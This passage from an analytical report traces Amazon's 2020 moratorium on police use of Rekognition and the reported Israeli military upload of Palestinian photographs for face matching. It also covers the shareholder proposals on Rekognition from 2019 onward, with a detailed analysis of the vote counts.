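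The moratorium probably restricts ICE even less. Deportation is a civil process, so a face search to find someone for deportation would ordinarily fall outside a rule about criminal investigations, whoever ran it. Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE branch that Amazon had sought as a customer in 2018, does investigate crimes, but it is a federal agency like the FBI. The moratorium therefore met part of the employees' first demand, by covering local police, and did not address the second, about Palantir and ICE.

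### Why Amazon stopped police use

Amazon did not say why it acted when it did (Pisani, 2020, *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year*). The timing suggests that it was responding to the protests that began after a white Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May. Jassy was still defending police use of Rekognition in February, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*. Amazon dropped that position 16 days after Floyd's death. Bloomberg's *Amazon will pause use of facial recognition software by police* (2020) called the pause "a major course change" for one of the technology's most strident defenders.

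IBM may have influenced Amazon's decision. Two days before Amazon's announcement, IBM told Congress that it was giving up general-purpose facial recognition, and Security Sales & Integration's *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for a Year* (2020) mentions the two decisions together. Microsoft spoke too late to have influenced Amazon. On 11 June, the day after Amazon's announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company had not been selling the technology to police and would not do so until there was a national law. His statement appears in a news report reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use*, which credits Amazon's move to pressure from police-reform and civil rights groups.

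The employees' own contribution is harder to establish. Their letter had not ended police sales in two years, and the announcement did not mention them. But employees, the ACLU, researchers and shareholders had together made Rekognition the best-known example of police facial recognition in the United States, and by the time of the protests there was already a specific demand that Amazon could meet. The consultations of early 2020 also suggest that the company was reconsidering its terms before Floyd's death, although new terms for police customers look more like preparation for continued sales than for a halt. Most likely, the protests determined when Amazon acted on a demand that the earlier campaigns had already made, but there is no way to tell how much the employees contributed to that outcome.

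### The terms of service and the Israeli photographs

Jassy's argument from the terms of service faced a harder test in November 2026. On 16 November, The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that an Israeli military department known as Rolling Stone had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition. Soldiers had routinely photographed displaced people at checkpoints in Gaza, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The military was by then a large Amazon customer through Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud agreement Israel had signed with Amazon and Google in 2021.

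Much about the Israeli military's reported use of Rekognition remains unproven. The Guardian's article did not reproduce the documents, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026). The Jerusalem Post wrote that the military reportedly used Rekognition to identify hostages and suspected terrorists, whereas BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short summary of coverage in Haaretz, called it unclear whether the system ever became operational. According to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, the documents do not establish what confidence threshold the military set, whether people reviewed the matches, or whether a match led to any particular arrest. Truzman (2026), in *What the Guardian Didn’t Explain About Amazon’s Facial Recognition Tool*, an article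 for the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting, objected that the newspaper never told readers what the tool can and cannot do.

The missing details about thresholds and review matter because the collection is so large. At the highest error rate in the iBeta test, a search of 3.5 million faces for someone not among them would return about four false matches on average. Photographs taken at a checkpoint may also be worse than those in the test.

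AWS said that it had no "visibility" into its customers' work and did not discuss its relationships with them without their consent. Israel's military declined to comment. Cloud providers have a good reason not to look at customers' data, since hospitals and banks would not store their records with a company that read them. But Jassy had promised that customers would lose access if Amazon found them violating people's rights, and Amazon will seldom find violations if it does not look at what its customers are doing.

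The reply also leaves out some of what AWS could know, and AWS's lack of visibility is partly a choice about how to run the service. The Guardian reported that the military department had told Amazon in advance that it intended to use Rekognition for facial recognition. AWS's terms require customers to provide information that it reasonably requests to check their compliance, and they let it suspend services over prohibited content that a customer does not remove within two business days of a warning. They also allow AWS to store the images that Rekognition processes and use them to improve the service, unless the customer opts out. AWS reserves the right to run automated checks for abuse on Amazon Bedrock, its service for generative AI models.

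Even with full knowledge, AWS might not have acted. The moratorium applies to police departments, and the rules on training, surveillance and disclosure apply to agencies whose main purpose is to investigate crime, so neither covers an army. Jassy invoked US constitutional rights in 2018, but the US Constitution does not bind Israel's military. AWS would have had to rely on its general terms, which require customers to obey applicable law, respect the rights of others and get any legally required consent from the people in the pictures. It would then have had to decide for itself whether a government at war was breaking those terms.

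## The shareholder proposals on Rekognition

Nineteen Amazon shareholders wrote to Bezos about Rekognition on 15 June 2018, six days before the employees did. *Fiduciary Oversight* (2018), their letter, which the ACLU published, asked him to halt the "expansion, further development, and marketing" of Rekognition to all governments until the board showed that it was overseeing the product and had adopted policies to protect people's rights. The signers included investment firms, such as Harrington Investments and Domini Impact Investments, and several orders of Catholic nuns.

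The shareholders shared the employees' concern for immigrants and people of colour, but they also made a financial argument. They wrote that surveillance technology could threaten customers' privacy and lower Amazon's share price, and pointed to Facebook's recent troubles as a warning. The errors they cited came from other companies' software. Police in South Wales, for instance, had received 2,685 matches in less than a year, and 2,451 were false alarms.

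### How a proposal reaches the ballot

A company cannot ignore a shareholder proposal as easily as Bezos could ignore a letter. Under a rule of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors who have held enough stock for long enough can have a proposal printed in the proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before the annual meeting. In 2019, investors qualified if they had held $2,000 of stock for a year.

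A company can leave a proposal out only if one of the rule's exceptions applies. The company sends its reasons to the SEC's staff, the investors may reply, and the staff say whether they would recommend action against the company for omitting the proposal. The staff's views are informal, according to the SEC (2019), and only a court can decide whether a company must include a proposal.

Each Amazon share carried one vote. To pass, a proposal needed a majority of the shares present or represented at the meeting and entitled to vote on it, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. When shareholders returned a proxy card without instructions, Amazon followed the board's voting recommendations and counted their shares against every shareholder proposal.

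Even if a majority of shareholders had voted for them, the two Rekognition proposals would not have forced the board to act. They were requests, and The Star's *US blocks Amazon efforts to stop shareholder votes on facial recognition* (2019) called them non-binding. Amazon is incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts the board in charge of running the company. If the board ignored a proposal that passed, shareholders could vote against the directors at the next election, but they could not cancel a contract themselves.

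### The two proposals of 2019

The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order, led the filing of the first proposal through the Tri-State Coalition for Responsible Investment. Their four co-filers were Azzad Asset Management, the Maryknoll Sisters and two Franciscan bodies. Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholders of technology companies, coordinated the effort. The filers represented $1.32 billion in assets, according to Open MIC's *Shareholders Press Amazon to Stop Selling Racially Biased Surveillance Tech to Government*.

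In this proposal, the filers asked the board to prohibit sales of Rekognition to governments unless it concluded, "after an evaluation using independent evidence", that the technology did not cause or contribute to "actual or potential violations" of civil and human rights (Amazon, *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Shareholders*, 2019). This condition was much stricter than GeekWire's phrase "without board approval", which makes it sound like a formality. Almost any tool for identifying people could contribute to a potential violation, so a board that took the wording literally could hardly have approved a sale. GeekWire's description of the proposal as a ban is therefore fair.

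Harrington Investments filed the second proposal, which would have left sales alone. It asked the board to commission an independent study of Rekognition and report to shareholders by 1 September 2019 on three questions:

- how far the technology might violate privacy or civil rights in the United States, or unfairly target people of colour, immigrants and activists;
- how far Amazon might sell it to repressive foreign governments;
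- what financial or operational risks followed from these problems.

Both groups cited the employees' protest as a business risk. The shareholders who proposed the ban wrote that the objections of 450 employees posed "a talent and retention risk", and Harrington mentioned damage to morale. Neither resolution would have affected Amazon's hosting of Palantir.

### Amazon's attempt to exclude them

Amazon asked the SEC's staff to let it omit both proposals. *Amazon must allow proposals on facial recognition technology and hate speech* (Nelson, 2019) describes the company's three grounds. First, Amazon argued that Rekognition, one of 165 AWS services, was too small a part of its business to matter economically. Second, it argued that the proposals concerned ordinary business, which the SEC's rule leaves to management, because they dealt only with possible misuse by customers in breach of Amazon's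 own rules. Third, it said Harrington's proposal duplicated the other. The staff rejected all three grounds and, on 3 April 2019, declined to reconsider.

Investors could vote on Rekognition, but the staff let Amazon omit a related proposal from the W. Andrew Mims Trust, which asked for a permanent board committee to review the "potential societal consequences" of Amazon's products. The trust's lawyer used Rekognition as a main example. On 28 March the staff found that the proposal did not focus on an issue that went beyond ordinary business.

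The board opposed both Rekognition proposals in the proxy statement, using much the same arguments Jassy had given staff in November 2018. It relied on AWS's acceptable use policy to deal with abuses, and said that in more than two years AWS had not received "a single report" of the harmful uses the filers described. Anyone could report abuse to AWS, but the absence of reports is weak evidence that none occurred, because people rarely learn that police have searched for their faces, and deputies in Washington County did not have to record their searches in police reports.

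In *Shareholder Rebuttal to Amazon.com, Inc* (2019), the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood and their co-filers disputed the board's faith in the policy. They cited press reports that a Mexico-based news site had left 540 million records about Facebook users openly stored on Amazon's servers. That case did not involve Rekognition, but it showed that customers could misuse AWS despite the policy. The filers also quoted Teresa Carlson, an AWS executive, who said "We have not drawn any lines there" when a reporter asked her in July 2018 about limits on defence work.

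The board also objected that the proposal for a study set a standard that "no technology, from automobiles to television, could satisfy". This objection fits the proposed ban better, because Harrington had asked how large the risks were, and a company can answer that without proving there are none.

The board's statement was still a fuller written answer than any the employees who signed the June 2018 letter are known to have received, but it was addressed to shareholders and came ten months later.

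### The vote of 22 May 2019

Shareholders rejected both proposals. The proposed ban won 2.4% of the votes and the proposed study 27.5%, as Dastin (2019) reported in *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*. These percentages count abstentions, and without abstentions the study's share was 28.2%.

Bezos controlled about 16% of Amazon's stock. Open MIC removed his shares and announced that 37% of "independent shareholders" had backed the study, in *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*. That may look too high, because taking 16% off the votes cast would raise the share only to about 34%. But his 16% was a share of all Amazon stock, and many other shareholders did not vote. The raw counts in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2019) allow a check:

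- Bezos's shares: 16% of 492,053,396, or about 78.7 million.
- Votes for or against the study: 94,208,150 + 239,591,730 = 333,799,880.
- Share in favour without Bezos: 94.2 million ÷ (333.8 million − 78.7 million) = 36.9%.

The organisers' figure is therefore right if Bezos voted all his shares against the study. He probably did, but his vote is not public. Counting abstentions lowers the figure to 35.8%. The remaining "independent" shareholders include Amazon's other directors and executives. The same calculation raises support for the ban to only 3.2%.

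Bezos held about 23% of the votes cast on the study proposal, including abstentions. With him opposed, a proposal needed about 65% of all the other votes to pass. His support would probably have been enough to pass the study proposal, since his shares and the 94.2 million in favour together made up 50.6% of the total, but it would have fallen short if his stake in Amazon was below about 15.6%.

The study received more than 11 times as many votes as the ban, so at least 91% of the shares that backed the study did not back the ban. Most of these investors wanted more information about the risks, or at least saw no harm in it, but would not tell the board to stop sales. The ban's strict condition may have put off some who would have accepted a milder limit.

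The 27.5% vote for the study is also weaker evidence of concern about facial recognition than it seems, because requests for reports on food waste, offensive products and the gender pay gap won similar support at the same meeting, between 25% and 27%. The proposed ban received the least support of the 12 shareholder proposals.

### The later votes

The shareholders who had proposed the ban then asked for a report instead. In their 2020 proposal, they requested a report on "customer due diligence", the checks a company makes on its buyers, which they compared with banks' checks against money laundering. In the text published by Open MIC, they named Palantir and its work for ICE, which brought the employees' second demand closer to a shareholder vote than it had been in 2019. This approach won far more support than the ban, with 40.3% of votes in favour by 2022.

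Harrington kept asking for its study. The table gives the share of votes in favour, leaving out abstentions.

| Annual meeting | Support for the Rekognition study |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 28.2% |
| 2020 | 32.0% |
| 2021 | 34.3% |
| 2022 | 40.7% |
| 2023 | 37.5% |
| 2024 | No more than about 30% |
| 2025 | Not on the ballot |
| 2026 | Not on the ballot |

The figures for 2020 to 2022 are calculated from the vote counts in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2020), *Form 8-K* (2021) and *Form 8-K* (2022). Amazon gave the proposals vague titles, and two in 2020 concerned customers' use of its technology, but both won about 32%. The 2023 figure comes from the database of Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network. ICCR (2024), a coalition of faith-based and other investors, published the 2024 proposal, which gives the 2023 result as 37.4%.

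Support for the proposals rose even after Amazon had stopped police use of Rekognition. Explaining its 2022 vote in PRI's *Rekognition*, the investor EFG Asset Management wrote that the moratorium showed Amazon recognised the risks, but that Amazon had not explained what it would do if Congress never passed a law. Another investor, Anima, gave the same reason in almost identical words in 2023. Both may have taken it from the same adviser, so such statements are a limited guide to what each investor thought about Rekognition.

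The later fall in support for the Rekognition proposals probably had little to do with facial recognition. Amazon noted in its response to the 2023 proposals that every resubmitted proposal it had been asked about won a smaller share of the vote than the year before. GeekWire's *Amazon shareholder proposals on warehouse and union issues lead voting* put support for the leading 2024 proposals, on warehouse conditions and unions, at only about 30%, and did not list the Rekognition study among them. Support for a report on packaging also fell, from 48.9% in 2022 to 13.6% in 2025.

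None of the eight shareholder proposals in Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2025) was for the study. The two closest, on the oversight of AI and its data, won 10% to 11% of the vote. For 2026, investors filed a more similar proposal, asking Amazon to report on whether its sales of AI and cloud services matched its own responsible AI principles. They cited its work for Israel and the Department of Homeland Security. PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence* lists the proposal as "Omitted", so shareholders never voted on it.

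That proposal's filers also cited an October 2025 investigation which found that the Project Nimbus contract forbids AWS to suspend Israel's access, even if Israel breaks AWS's terms of service. If that is correct, AWS had promised Israel not to use the sanction that Jassy presented to staff in 2018 as the safeguard against abuse.

Several investor groups accused the board of "unilaterally" leaving out new proposals and responded by urging votes against four directors, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*. Every nominee won a majority at the May meeting, according to Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth*.

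There is no sign that Amazon ever commissioned the study. Harrington was still asking for it in 2024, five years after the first vote. In 2023 Amazon responded to the concern by citing its contract rules, customer training and consultation with outside experts such as the company Credo AI. The iBeta test that Amazon later cited measured the software's errors, a small part of what Harrington wanted to know.

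### The employees' climate proposal

Amazon pays many of its corporate staff partly in stock, and employees who own shares can file proposals themselves. For the 2019 meeting, 28 current and former employees filed a proposal asking Amazon to report on how it would reduce its dependence on fossil fuels and prepare for disruption from climate change. More than 7,600 colleagues publicly supported it, as did Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, the two largest firms that advise investors on how to vote.

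The climate proposal won 29.8% of the vote, or 30.9% excluding abstentions. The employees announced a figure of about 41%, which also excludes Bezos's shares. About 17 times as many employees supported the climate proposal as had signed the letter on police and ICE by October 2018, yet it finished only about two percentage points ahead of the proposal for a Rekognition study. Staff signatures can attract attention and persuade investors, but large shareholders decide the vote.

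The employees who opposed Rekognition left shareholder proposals to outside investors. Filing their own would have let them write the request, put their case to every shareholder and make the board publish a reply. They would probably have had to request a report rather than a ban, since the vote on the proposed ban showed how few investors would support ending sales.

A shareholder proposal that fails can still lead to a change. In 2019, a proposal to let holders of 20% of Amazon's shares call a special meeting, down from 30%, failed with 35.3% of the vote. A year later the board itself proposed 25%, and shareholders approved it. The proposal for an independent study of Rekognition won a larger share of the vote in 2022 and 2023, but the board did not offer a similar compromise. Unlike a change to the meeting rules, a study could have given critics evidence against a product that Amazon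 wanted to keep selling.
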